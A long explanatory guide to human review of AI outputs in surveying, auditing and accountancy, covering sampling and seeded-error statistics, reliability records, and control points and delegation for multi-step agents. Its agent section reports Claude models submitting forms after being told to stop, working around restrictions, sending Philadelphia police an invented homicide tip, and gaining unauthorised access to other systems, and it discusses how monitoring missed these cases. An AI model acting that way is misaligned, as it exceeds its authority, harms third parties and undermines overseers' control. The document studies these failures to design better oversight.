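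The surveying firm can use this method by asking a second model whether the clause counts the five years from the start of the term or from the date of the lease, rather than whether 24 June 2028 is correct. Ordinary software can then calculate the date from the answer.

A checker is most useful if it finds errors that surveyors miss. Suppose it catches 12 of the 20 wrong dates. If surveyors still catch 70% of the other 8, 2 or 3 remain. If surveyors would have caught all 12 themselves, 6 remain, the same as without the checker, though the firm may have saved some time.

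AI can also help a firm decide what people should check. Jain and colleagues' fact-checker was right about 87.7% of sentences. When people took over the 15% it was least confident about, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when they could see the evidence it had found. The method depends on reliable confidence scores, and people don't review the errors the AI makes confidently.

A good checker can make staff worse at finding errors themselves. In a simulation in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026), an organisation with a very good checker detected 99.3% of errors while the checker worked, but only 21.5% when it first failed, because staff had stopped practising. An organisation with a weaker checker detected 86.8% while it worked and 75.0% when it first failed. In a study of real hospitals, doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of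 colonoscopies done without AI before AI assistance was introduced, and in 22.4% afterwards. That study was observational, so other changes may have contributed to the fall. The firm should test its surveyors without the checker as well as with it.

Approval by an AI checker does not count as human review. Under the FRC's definition, a human in the loop has to be a person. Under the ICO's draft guidance, a firm avoids the rules on solely automated decisions only if a person considers every decision. A surveyor may consider a checker's result when deciding whether an output is reliable, but she still has to make the decision herself. If the checker passes 900 dates and she reads the other 100, a person has reviewed only 100 of the 1,000 dates.

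### What a sample of 50 can find

Suppose the firm checks 50 random dates each month instead of every date. At a 2% error rate, the sample has about a 64% chance of containing at least one wrong date (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). The surveyor notices only 70% of errors, so she has about a 51% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.986⁵⁰). In almost half of all months, she will find no errors in the sample while about 20 wrong dates go to clients.

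Because the surveyor misses some errors, the true error rate could be as high as about 8% (at the 95% confidence level), or 80 wrong dates a month, even if the surveyor finds no errors in a sample of 50. If the true rate were 2%, the firm would need to sample about 213 dates to have a 95% chance of noticing at least one error, which would take 21 hours.

Small samples are better at detecting high error rates. If an update raised the error rate to 10%, the surveyor would have a 97% chance of finding an error among 50 dates. At a 2% error rate, the surveyor would have a 99% chance of finding at least one error within six months of monthly samples, but by then the tool would have produced about 120 wrong dates.

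This matters for rules that allow sampling. Pullinger and Rowlands do not specify a size for the dip samples they require, and the firm remains accountable for every output. The firm could therefore comply by checking 50 dates a month and still be accountable for nearly all the errors. On average, those checks would directly correct less than one wrong date a month.

The firm should decide what error rate it needs to notice and how soon, calculate the sample size from that, and record the calculation. It should also sample rare types of lease separately, because if only 20 of the 1,000 leases are farm leases, a random sample of 50 will contain about one. If the surveyor finds an error in the sample, she should correct it and search the 950 unchecked dates for the same fault, since one error in 50 suggests that there are probably others.

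### Measuring the catch rate with seeded errors

The simplest way to measure a catch rate is to plant known mistakes, or seeded errors, in the review queue and count how many the reviewers find. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes this for companies that develop advanced AI, and compares it to testing medical laboratories with samples whose results are known but undisclosed. The proposed test would measure the share of flaws that get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. A firm with an AI checker should also measure the share of errors that both the checker and the reviewers miss, because only those errors affect the client.

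Good seeds are hard to write. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), a researcher inserted 100 errors into academic papers, but AI reviewers found the first batch so easily that the test was useless. Some of the better errors came from deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how a key measure was calculated. The surveying firm can base its seeds on errors the tool has made, and should include omissions, such as a later deed that the tool left out.

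As Gan and Gan point out, the result applies only to the kinds of error the firm planted. They also suggest including correct outputs and counting how many the reviewer wrongly rejects, because someone who rejects everything would otherwise look perfect. The firm should first have someone independently verify that these outputs are correct. An AI checker needs the same two tests. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), people reviewed all 316 problems that an AI checker reported in a set of papers to see which were real, and then planted 90 mistakes to see how many the checker found.

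If surveyors find 70% of the seeds, the uncertainty depends on how many there were:

| Seeded errors | Range for the true catch rate (95% confidence) | Wrong dates left per month |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 48% to 86% | 3 to 10 |
| 50 | 56% to 81% | 4 to 9 |
| 100 | 60% to 78% | 4 to 8 |
| 200 | 63% to 76% | 5 to 7 |

About 100 seeds give a usable estimate for the team. Planting all 100 in one month would make errors about six times as common and probably put everyone on their guard. Planting ten a month for ten months would be less noticeable, raising the number of errors in the queue only from 20 to 30 a month. If five surveyors share the 100 seeds, each sees only 20, which is too few to rank the surveyors or to discipline the one with the lowest score.

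The firm must also make sure that no seed reaches a client. The safest way is to plant errors in copies of finished jobs, never in live files. The firm should change the client's name and get any permission it needs. Someone outside the review team should keep the list of seeds. The software should prevent anyone from sending a seeded job or adding its date to the firm's diary, and show the surveyor the error as soon as she finishes her review. At the end of each month, the person with the list should account for every seed. If one is missing, the firm should hold that batch until the seed is found.

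Surveyors should know that the firm plants errors, but not when. Knowing this may make them more careful, so the measured catch rate will be accurate only while the firm keeps planting errors. That is a good reason to continue, and doing so regularly also gives surveyors something to find when real errors have become rare.

### Why override rates and review times mislead

An override rate is the share of outputs that reviewers change or reject. Many systems record it automatically, so it is tempting to use it as a measure of quality. But the same rate can describe very different situations. In each of these cases, surveyors correct 14 of 1,000 dates:

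| Tool's error rate | Surveyors' catch rate | Overrides | Wrong dates left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 100% | 14 | 0 |
| 2% | 70% | 14 | 6 |
| 10% | 14% | 14 | 86 |

A low override rate may mean that the tool is good or that the surveyors aren't paying attention. A high rate may mean that they are catching many errors or changing correct dates. Someone should check a sample of the overrides to see which.

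Seeded errors make the override rate much more informative. Dividing the number of correct overrides by the share of seeded errors that surveyors catch estimates how many errors the tool made. Suppose correct overrides fall from 14 to 5 in 1,000 after an update. If surveyors still catch 70% of the seeded errors, the tool now makes about 7 errors in 1,000 and has probably improved. If they catch only 25%, the tool still makes about 20, and surveyors are missing more of them.

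Review times have a similar weakness. Nobody can read a lease in two seconds, but ten minutes may only mean that the surveyor left the file open while she made a phone call. An average also leaves out how much the times vary. If she spends eleven minutes on half the dates and one minute on the other half, her average is still six, but by Lijo's curve about 9 wrong dates get through instead of 6. The firm should look at the spread of times, especially the shortest ones.

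### When to change the review, restrict the tool or withdraw it

The firm should decide in advance which results will require a change and who can order it. Otherwise a manager who has just paid for the tool may find a reason to wait for another month's figures.

A low catch rate is a reason to change the review if the tool's error rate hasn't changed. If surveyors find 85% of misread dates but only 30% of omitted deeds, the firm could add a separate search for deeds, allow time for it and plant new errors to test whether it works. Telling surveyors to be more careful probably won't help much. If the catch rate falls for every type of error, the firm should look first at workload.

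If most of the errors are in one kind of work, or surveyors still miss them after the firm changes the review, the firm should restrict the tool. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, a hospital committee limits an AI diagnostic tool to certain groups of patients. The surveying firm might keep the tool for typed leases with a single review clause and go back to reading farm leases without it.

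Withdrawing the tool makes sense when clients would be better off without it. If surveyors working by hand get 1% of dates wrong and take 15 minutes per lease, they make 10 errors in 1,000 leases and take 250 hours. If an update raises the tool's error rate to 5%, the six-minute check leaves 15 errors, more than working by hand. Doubling the check to twelve minutes would leave 4 or 5 errors and still take only 200 hours. If the firm can't find the extra 100 hours, it should suspend the tool until the supplier fixes it. McNerlin and colleagues note that checking can take longer than doing the task independently, and then there is little reason to keep the tool.

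A firm should respond faster to a serious error that clients cannot undo. If the tool causes a landlord to miss a final deadline, the firm should stop using it for that kind of lease the same day and check earlier work for the same fault, even if the month's catch rate was excellent.

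## Recording the review of each piece of work

A firm needs a record of each review to show whether anyone checked a particular piece of work, such as the lease summary behind one client's report. Tests with seeded errors measure only the share of a tool's mistakes that the firm's surveyors catch, such as 70%. A colleague taking over the job, a client questioning the advice, or a regulator or court examining what went wrong may need the record to find out what the reviewer checked and why she relied on the output.

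Auditors have a useful test of whether a record is detailed enough. Under the FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 230 (Revised June 2016) Audit Documentation* (2025), an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit must be able to understand from the file what the team did, what it found and what significant judgements it made. The team can explain the file orally, but an oral explanation alone does not adequately support the work. A surveying firm could apply the same test by asking whether a surveyor from another firm would understand its file if the author had left.

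A lawsuit in Connecticut shows what can happen when a team doesn't keep a full record of its prompts. The Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental group, is suing Shell over a fuel terminal. Its expert witness, the historian Naomi Oreskes, used GPT-4o to filter documents, so the model helped determine what she read. In November 2026 a federal judge ruled that her team's prompts were part of the basis for her opinions and that the group must disclose them by 18 December, according to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026). But nobody had kept a complete set. E&E News' *Climate lawsuit hints at how courts may treat AI* reports that the group had already objected that it would have to disclose prompts that do not exist.

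The judge was upholding an order from May, apparently the first in which a federal court required an expert to disclose AI prompts, according to Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness’s AI Prompts* (2026). The ruling does not cover ordinary surveys, but a surveyor who might have to give expert evidence in a US court should save any prompts that determine which documents she reads.

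### The surveyor's reliability decision

Pullinger and Rowlands specify what a surveyor must include in the written reliability decision that RICS requires for AI outputs with a material impact:

- any relevant assumptions
- the main concerns about the output's reliability, including the reliability of any underlying data
- the reason for each concern
- whether anything could lessen each concern
- how the concerns affect the output's overall reliability, with a conclusion on whether the firm can reasonably use it for its intended purpose.

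A named, appropriately qualified surveyor must prepare the decision or supervise the person who does, and must accept responsibility for the use of the output. RICS's *Responsible use of AI* explains that naming the surveyor makes someone accountable and identifies a person who can explain the decision later.

If the surveyor concludes that the output is not good enough, she or her firm must tell the client in writing and include the reasoning or a summary of it. Read literally, this requirement applies even if she discards the AI summary and reads the leases herself.

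Dip samples can generally replace individual decisions if the firm automates outputs or produces them in high volume. The standard gives no figure for "high volume". Sorting 3,000 photographs clearly counts, but summarising five leases a week probably does not. For each sample, the firm should record which outputs the reviewer checked and what the reviewer found.

A firm may also skip the written decision because it thinks an output has no material impact, but RICS's Regulatory Tribunal has the final say on that. RICS warns that even using an AI assistant to write emails to clients may have a material impact. In a borderline case, writing a short decision is safer than having to justify not writing one.

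### One decision that passes and one that fails

Suppose a client is thinking of buying a small office building with four tenants. The firm's AI tool summarises the leases, and a surveyor uses the summary to report on the building's income. Her reliability decision might read:

> This decision concerns the AI summary of the four leases at 12 Mill Street, which we need for our report on the building's income. I assume that the seller has sent us every lease and later deed.
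>
> The summary may omit unusual terms. The supplier cannot describe the model's training data, and the tool missed such terms in 3 of our 40 test leases. I therefore read all four leases in full. The summary left out the cap on Unit 2's service charge (clause 9.4), so I added it.
>
> Unit 3's lease mentions a 2021 deed that we do not have and that may have changed the rent. I have asked the seller's solicitor for it.
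>
> As corrected, the summary is reliable enough to use for Units 1, 2 and 4. We cannot use it for Unit 3 until I have read the deed. I accept responsibility for its use on this basis.
>
> Helen Marsh MRICS, 4 November 2026

A busier firm might write this instead:

> The surveying team reviewed the AI summary of the leases with professional judgement and scepticism. We found it accurate, have no significant concerns and approve it for use.

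The second version fails because it omits the surveyor's name, any assumptions and the purpose for which the summary is reliable. The team might have had no concerns, but a reader can't tell why. The same two sentences would fit any building, and someone could have written them before the tool produced the summary.

Another surveyor can check Marsh's version in a few minutes by opening clause 9.4. The omission matters because a cap limits the tenant's share of the building's running costs, and the buyer would have to cover the rest. A colleague who takes over the job can also see that the 2021 deed is still missing. Because Marsh has found the summary unusable for Unit 3, she must tell the client so in writing.

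The reviewer's decision does not prove that she read every page, and she may have missed other errors. If she had found no errors, she could have listed the clauses she compared with the summary, so that someone could repeat the comparison.

### What else belongs on the job file

The RICS list does not include the tool's version, the prompt or the documents the surveyor opened. A fuller record has eight items:

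| Item | Entry for Mill Street | How it may help later |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | The lease tool, version 4.2 | Shows whether a fault found later affected this job |
| Input | The firm's standard prompt and four leases | Shows whether the tool had the right documents |
| Output as received | The unedited summary | Separates the tool's mistakes from the surveyor's |
| Sources opened | All four leases, in full | Shows what she could compare the summary with |
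| Changes made | Added the cap on Unit 2's service charge | Shows an error that she caught |
| Reasons | The cap reduces the buyer's income | Shows that she understood why the error mattered |
| Reviewer | Helen Marsh | Gives others someone to ask |
| Date and time | 4 November, two days before the report went out | Shows that her review could still change the advice |

The AI tool's original output is the easiest part of the record to lose, because surveyors often type their corrections over it. It is worth keeping, even though auditors generally don't have to keep superseded drafts, because without it nobody can see what the reviewer corrected. The firm can also use the mistakes in it to test the tool's next version.

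### What auditors keep centrally and on the audit file

The FRC's *AI in audit* (June 2025) divides the documentation of an AI tool between a central file and the audit file. The central file covers the tool itself, much like the system file for a tool that a surveying firm builds. It records what the tool does, when it is suitable and why the firm is confident that it works. It also holds the history of approved and retired versions, and the training material, including ways to reduce automation bias. If the firm bought the tool and can't get all of this information, it may rely on an independent assurance opinion for some of it.

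On the audit file, the team briefly describes the tool and its purpose. It may also need to record:

- the version, unless the software allows only the latest approved one
- any changes to the settings, and the data or prompts the team entered
- why the tool suited this audit, and how the team made sure the input data was complete and accurate
- evidence that the firm approved the tool for this audit, unless it approved it for every audit
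- how the team used the results.

The FRC expects more documentation in the central file if many teams use a tool, and more on the audit file if the tool or its use is bespoke. For example, if one team writes its own prompts to analyse a film distributor's royalty deals, nobody could work out from the central file what that team did.

The FRC's example of a retailer's audit includes the kind of judgement that belongs on the audit file. A tool searches the company's journals (entries in its accounts) for signs of fraud and flags some whose values are unusual for entries with that description at that time. The auditors find that the values are correct, so they suspect that similar entries the tool did not flag may be the unusual ones. These turn out to be genuine transactions with the wrong descriptions. The auditors document why they concluded that none was fraudulent and why the wrong descriptions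 were confined to those entries, which a list of the tool's flags would not have included.

Some uses need much less documentation. A chatbot that answers questions about the firm's methods may not need to appear in the audit file. If a team checks everything a research tool produces against the cited sources, it can write less about the tool. A team that runs a tool several times can decide whether to document each run or only the last. Recording only the last run is risky if the earlier ones gave different answers, because a reader might suspect that the team kept trying until it got the answer it wanted.

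### What an approval log can show

Many systems automatically record reviews in entries such as "14.02, summary approved, user 17". Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that a bare log of this kind cannot show that the reviewer was able to intervene. That ability depends on whether the reviewer had the authority to stop the output and enough time to do so, and the log records neither.

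Janssen's test, "evidentiary adequacy", applies to yes-or-no questions about specific events. A record is enough to answer such a question only if it connects the events to the relevant legal category and includes the relationship on which the answer depends. For the lease summary, the firm would have to record that user 17 was a surveyor with authority to reject it, that she had the leases from 13.10, and that the report could not go out before she approved it. Making the log tamper-proof would not supply these facts, because it would show only that nobody has altered the entry. The logs that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems can lack the same kind of information.

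Janssen argues for the test but reports no experimental results. He plans to give three panels of experts different versions of the same records and compare their answers, but had not recruited the experts when he published the paper in July 2026. He accepts that the test might be trivial if the records firms already keep contain the missing information.

He also accepts that a record can pass the test and still be false or incomplete. Even a true record would show only that the surveyor could have judged the summary, and her correction to Unit 2 is better evidence that she did judge it.

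### Records written late or by the AI

The FRC's auditing standard states that documentation written after the work is likely to be less accurate. UK auditors have 60 days after signing the audit report to finish assembling the file, but this time is for administration, not new audit work. If they add or change anything later, they must record why, who did it and when, and who reviewed it.

A surveyor who forgets to write down her reliability decision should date the late note with the day she actually writes it and explain what she based it on. If she reopens the leases to write it, she can show that the summary is accurate, but not that she checked it before advising the client. A note written after a complaint is even weaker evidence, because by then she knows which clause matters.

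An AI-written record can be worthless as evidence of review. The lease tool could generate "the surveyor compared every clause with the original lease" even if she had never opened it. Software is better suited to recording events it handles itself, such as which version ran and when someone opened a file, although opening a lease does not prove that anyone read it. The surveyor should write the reasons for her decision herself. A manager can look for automatic or copied text by reading twenty decisions together. If they all express the same concern in the same words, the surveyors probably did not think about each output separately.

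### What clients can see

Under the RICS standard, the terms of engagement must tell clients in advance which parts of the service will involve AI, and include the details on timing, insurance and opting out mentioned earlier. They must also explain how clients can contest the use of AI and seek redress if it has harmed them. For Mill Street, the firm might write that it uses AI to summarise leases, that a surveyor also reads every lease, and that the client can ask for a summary without AI.

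Clients can ask for more information later. RICS tells them that they are entitled to know:

- what type of AI system the firm used
- how it basically works and what its limitations are
- what checks the firm made before using it
- how the firm identifies and manages the risks
- what the firm decided about the reliability of the output.

A surveyor should therefore write each reliability decision assuming that the client will read it, and leave out other clients' names and confidential details. A firm that relies on dip samples may have no decision about a particular client's output, so it should be ready to explain its sampling instead.

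### Retention, confidentiality and privilege

The RICS standard does not specify how long to keep these records. Audit firms ordinarily keep theirs for at least five years from the date of the audit report. For other firms, the time limit for legal claims is a sensible guide. Under the Limitation Act 1980, a client in England usually has six years to sue for breach of contract, and can bring some negligence claims over hidden problems up to 15 years after the mistake. A landlord who discovers a missed rent review after seven years may still have a claim, and a firm that deleted its review records after five years could struggle to defend itself.

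The firm should save its own copy of the output and prompts, since a supplier may delete them within weeks. Data protection law does not allow the firm to keep personal data for longer than it needs, so it should set a deletion date for the documents as well as the record of the decision.

Lawyers also have to protect legal professional privilege, the right to keep certain confidential legal communications from the other side in a dispute. Solicitors Journal's *AI use and legal professional privilege risk* reports that, in a 2026 immigration decision, the UK's Upper Tribunal remarked that putting confidential documents into an open tool such as ChatGPT would "breach client confidentiality and waive legal privilege". The tribunal treated closed tools differently. According to Capital Law's *AI and waiver of legal professional privilege*, these carry less risk because they often do not store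 or use what people enter, and their contracts control how the supplier keeps data. The decision does not bind the High Court, but Sir Colin Birss, one of that court's senior judges, has said that privilege is unlikely to cover exchanges with public AI systems.

US courts have reached different results, on different facts, about whether work product protection covers exchanges with AI. Wilson Elser's *Divergent Two Federal Courts Chart Seemingly Opposite Paths on Work Product Protection* describes two rulings from February 2026. One court refused to protect a criminal defendant's exchanges with Claude before his lawyer became involved. The other protected the ChatGPT prompts of a woman representing herself, because she had prepared them for her lawsuit.

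Surveyors have less protection than lawyers because the UK Supreme Court held in *Prudential* (2013) that legal advice privilege covers only advice from lawyers. A surveyor's prompts and reliability decisions may therefore become evidence unless prepared for litigation. Linklaters' *A waiver of privilege* suggests asking staff how they would feel if their chatbot conversations were read aloud at a tribunal. Staff should not delete their prompts in response, because that could look much worse. They can keep the record factual, refer to confidential documents by name instead of copying them in, and avoid using a public chatbot to write it.

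### The time that records take

RICS argues that reliability decisions are not new work, because surveyors already had to judge what they relied on. It also argues that non-compliance is likely to cost far more than compliance. Even if the judging is not new, writing it down takes time that surveyors could spend checking.

Under Lijo's model of checking, surveyors who spend two of their six minutes per rent review date filling in the record would catch about 55% of the errors instead of 70%. Of the 20 wrong dates the tool produces in every 1,000, about 9 would then reach clients instead of 6. The firm should therefore allow extra time for the record, or have software enter the version, input and date so that the surveyor writes only what she checked, what she changed and why.

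Some professionals also object that forms replace judgement. A surveyor with fifteen boxes to complete may concentrate on the boxes instead of the lease. The FRC partly agrees. It warns that too much documentation can take time away from work that would do more for audit quality, and its auditing standard does not require auditors to document every judgement or add checklists for things the file already shows.

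The same standard suggests that writing down significant judgements improves them. This is plausible, since explaining why she trusted the summary would almost certainly make Marsh consider where it might be wrong, whereas she could tick a "reviewed" box without doing so.

A firm can test whether writing reasons affects how many errors its staff catch. It could give two groups of surveyors the same total time and the same planted errors, and have one group write reasons while the other only ticks a box. If the group that writes reasons catches fewer errors, the firm should shorten the form, keeping whatever its rules require and whatever a colleague would need to take over the job.

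## Supervising AI agents that act over many steps

An AI agent can make a mistake early in a job and base all its later work on it before anyone sees a result. Suppose an accountancy firm uses an agent to prepare a tax return for a self-employed photographer. The agent reads his bank statements, sorts the payments, calculates his profit, fills in the return and drafts an email asking him to approve it. If it mistakes an £8,400 transfer from his savings for income, it calculates his profit as £61,400 instead of £53,000. At a marginal rate of 42%, his bill is £3,528 too high. His advance payments for the following year depend on that bill, so they rise by the same amount.

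If an AI agent sorts payments incorrectly, an accountant who reviews only the finished tax return sees a plausible profit and correct arithmetic. She has to go back to the sorting step to find the mistake.

Errors become likely in long jobs even if each step is reliable. An agent with a 99% chance of getting each step right has an 82% chance of getting all 20 steps right in a 20-step job and a 37% chance of getting all 100 right in a 100-step job, assuming that errors are independent and the agent never corrects them. The FRC also warns that later steps can magnify an error that was insignificant at first. In a long job, the model may have to compress its record of the work, which can gradually change the goal. For example, "claim only expenses with receipts" might become "claim expenses". The model may also invent a conclusion and attribute it to an earlier step.

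A firm can reduce these risks by having the system keep a separate record of the goal and the main intermediate results, and check the final output against the original goal. Removing unnecessary steps also helps, because each step can introduce an error.

Some actions are also hard to undo. The firm can usually amend a UK tax return for a year after the filing deadline, but it can't take back an email that sent the photographer's bank statements to a stranger. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), includes reversibility among the factors that determine how risky an agent is.

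### Where the agent has to stop

The FRC describes three kinds of trigger for a control point: an intermediate output is ready, the agent proposes a certain action, or a certain amount of time or activity has passed. In the FRC's contract-review example, the tool itself can also refer a question to the auditor.

Stopping at fixed stages suits work that follows a predictable order. The tax agent could always stop after sorting the payments, when the accountant has a good chance of noticing the £8,400 transfer. But the designer has to predict where errors will occur. If the agent later reclassifies a payment to resolve a discrepancy, it has already passed the point where it stops for review. The firm can prevent this by requiring a new approval whenever the list changes. A limit on time or activity can stop an agent that keeps repeating the same step, but it may also stop the agent when there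 is nothing useful to review.

Triggers based on the proposed action are the best protection against irreversible steps, such as sending an email, but they work only for actions someone thought to list. They also come late in the job, so the accountant may approve the email without rechecking the figures in it.

IMDA also suggests stopping when an agent behaves unusually, such as by opening a database unrelated to its work. The firm might require approval if a client's profit differs by more than 25% from last year's. That rule would stop the agent for a photographer who had an unusually good year. But it would miss the £8,400 mistake if his profit last year was £52,000, because the difference would be only 18%.

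Letting the agent decide when to escalate saves the most time, because the accountant sees only the difficult cases. It is also the least dependable kind of control point, because the agent escalates only the cases it rates as uncertain. If it confidently labels the savings transfer as a client's payment, it will continue without asking. The accountant may answer ten sensible questions about ambiguous receipts and conclude that the agent is cautious, without hearing about the transfer.

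Anthropic reported in February 2026 that on the most complex tasks, its coding agent, Claude Code, stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. This doesn't show that it stopped in the right places. The accountancy firm could test its own agent on 50 old files, each with one known trap. If the agent asks about only 35 of the traps, the firm needs other control points to catch the remaining 15.

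Every control point also depends on the person responding, who may misunderstand the task or trust the agent too readily, as the FRC notes.

### Approval fatigue

People who receive many requests for approval tend to pay less attention to each one. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of the agent's permission requests. Like an override rate, that figure alone doesn't show whether users were careless, since most of the requests may have been harmless.

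Many users stop approving individual actions. In its February figures, Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action ("in the loop") to monitoring the work and stepping in when needed ("on the loop"). That may be reasonable for programmers, who often find out quickly that code doesn't work. It is riskier for a tax return, because the client may pay the wrong amount without noticing the error.

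IMDA accepts that people can't continuously oversee every agent as use grows, and warns that trying to do so can cause alert fatigue. It advises reserving approvals for significant steps and keeping each request short, with the risk clearly stated. For example, "Send this email to the client? It includes his bank balance" is a better request than "Approve step 14?" The person can also edit the agent's plan before a complex job starts, and the firm can require a written reason for approving or refusing a high-risk action.

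The tax agent might sort 400 payments. Approving them one at a time, at ten seconds each, would take the accountant about 67 minutes. She would probably find more errors by spending that time on the 25 largest payments and every transfer between the client's own accounts.

A case study in IMDA's framework shows how a company can limit the number of approvals. Dayos, which sells automation software, scored each type of internal IT request on how much harm an error would do, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles the easiest 60% of requests, such as password resets, with only the user's confirmation, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, an engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a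 year in licences but gives no error rates, so the case is better evidence that the arrangement is practical than that it is safe.

### What regulators ask now

Singapore's government launched its framework for AI agents on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA expanded it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Under the framework, organisations and the people who oversee agents remain accountable for what the agents do. Organisations should give each agent its own identity and tie it to a person, department or supervising agent. People generally should not give an agent more access than they have themselves, and the organisation should record each delegation clearly. For example, a trainee who can't open the photographer's file shouldn't be able to send an agent to read it.

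The framework also recommends dividing responsibility between teams. At PwC Singapore, three coordinated agents draft sections of internal reports. The owner of the use case is responsible for whether it is appropriate, a risk team advises on controls, and the developers monitor changes to the model. The staff who use a draft must review and approve it. This division is sensible because someone reviewing a draft is unlikely to notice a change to the model.

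In the United States, FINRA warned brokers in its December 2025 annual oversight report that AI agents may act without human approval or beyond their intended authority, and that their many steps can make an outcome hard to trace. It suggested that firms consider where to put a human in the loop and how to track and restrict what agents do. The report created no new rules, but a broker whose agent exceeds its authority will have difficulty arguing that the risk was unforeseeable.

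The ICO issued a call for evidence on agents in October 2026. It warned that companies remain responsible for protecting personal data even when AI acts autonomously (Hodge, 2026, *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*). If the tax agent sends the photographer's bank statements to the wrong person, the firm can't excuse itself by saying that nobody told the agent to do it.

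### A written delegation for a tax return

Ojeda (2026) argues in *When AI Starts Taking Action* that assistance, delegation and autonomous execution create different demands for accountability for tax and accounting professionals. An accountant who asks a chatbot about an expense still carries out each step herself. If she hands the whole return to an agent, the firm needs to write down how much authority it has given the agent.

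For the photographer's return, the delegation might look like this:

| Part | Terms | How the firm enforces them |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent may do alone | Read this client's records for the tax year, sort payments, calculate tax, and draft the return and emails | The agent has read-only access to one client's records, which ends with the job |
| What needs the accountant's approval | The sorted payments before any calculation, later changes to them, any new type of expense claim, and every email to the client | The software blocks the next step until she approves |
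| What is barred | Everything else, including submitting the return, moving money and opening other clients' files | The agent has no filing password or payment access |
| Who can stop it | The accountant or any colleague for this job, and the head of tax for all jobs | A stop button cancels pending actions and removes the agent's access |
| What the system logs | Files opened, the category and source of each payment, changes of plan, requests and answers, and attempts at barred actions, with times and the agent's identity and version | The agent cannot edit the log |

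The accountant submits the return herself after the client has approved it. She also writes the usual review record, because the agent's log can't show why she accepted its figures.

The firm withholds the filing password because the agent may submit a return even when told not to. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases of its Claude models wrongly submitting sensitive forms on real websites. In one test, Anthropic told Claude to fill in forms and stop before the final step. Claude submitted forms several times because it expected another confirmation page, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). An AI tax agent with the password could file an unapproved return in the same way. IMDA also prefers access controls to prompts, and its case study on OpenClaw, an open-source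 agent platform, recommends attempting forbidden actions before deployment to confirm that the controls work.

The delegation bars "everything else" because a list of forbidden actions can have gaps. In another of Anthropic's tests, the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. But Anthropic acknowledged that they "did not rule out form submissions" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026).

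The firm should also specify what the agent must do if it can't finish. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its report to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). If the tax agent can't open a bank statement, it might estimate the missing income from last year's return. The delegation should require it to stop and tell the accountant that it couldn't open the statement.

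### Logs that nobody reads

In the test with the gap in its instructions, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July 2026, it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip describing a sighting it had invented.

Novaknown reports that Anthropic had a log of the test but did not find the tip in it until 28 September, 72 days later. The company told the police on 7 October. It had started reviewing old tests in July, but began with cybersecurity tests and left those it considered lower-risk until last. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

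The police system had marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to investigators. Anthropic describes the real-world impact of the cases in its report as minimal, which seems fair, but its monitoring did not prevent harm here. The log let Anthropic reconstruct what had happened, but it could not serve as oversight in July because nobody was reading it. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

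AI makes it manageable to search agents' logs, but it can miss things. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an AI search of about 141,000 records of earlier tests, which found three cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The search missed a set of relevant records, and Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, only in August. It then widened the search to about 481 million records. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. Reviewing those at one minute each would have taken a person about 90 working years.

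The accountancy firm has far fewer logs, so it can assign people to read the important parts. The accountant can check the payment categories before she approves the list. A colleague outside the tax team can read a few complete logs each month, including some from jobs that seemed to go well. If the agent attempts a barred action, the system should stop it automatically and alert the head of tax. If that happens on a Friday evening when nobody is on duty, the agent should stay stopped until someone reads the log on Monday.

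## When human control fails, and who answers for it

In the best-known failure of human control in consulting, an outsider found the mistakes. In July 2025, Australia's employment department published a report on its system for penalising unemployed people who missed their obligations. The department had commissioned the report from Deloitte for about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, a welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited a nonexistent book, supposedly written by a colleague on a subject outside her field. He found up to 20 errors, including an invented quotation from a court judgment.

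The department published a corrected version in October. It disclosed that Deloitte had used GPT-4o for part of the work, which the first version had not mentioned. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the recommendations had not changed, but Rudge was not reassured. In places the new version replaced one invented source with several real ones, which suggested to him that the original claim had not come from any particular source.

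The consultant who drafted the report, the partner who approved it and the official who accepted it could each have looked for the book in a library catalogue. Checking about 140 references at two minutes each would have taken less than five hours. Deloitte said only that it had resolved the matter with its client, so outsiders can't tell whether the references were checked badly or not at all.

### Two law firms with AI policies

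More is known about failures in court, because judges can order lawyers to explain themselves. On 22 January 2026, Richard Rollo of the Delaware firm Richards, Layton & Finger filed a brief in a dispute over legal fees. Rollo chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, according to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026). He had drafted and shortened the arguments with help from an AI search tool that the firm was still testing. He asked a junior attorney and a paralegal to check the citations, then filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself.

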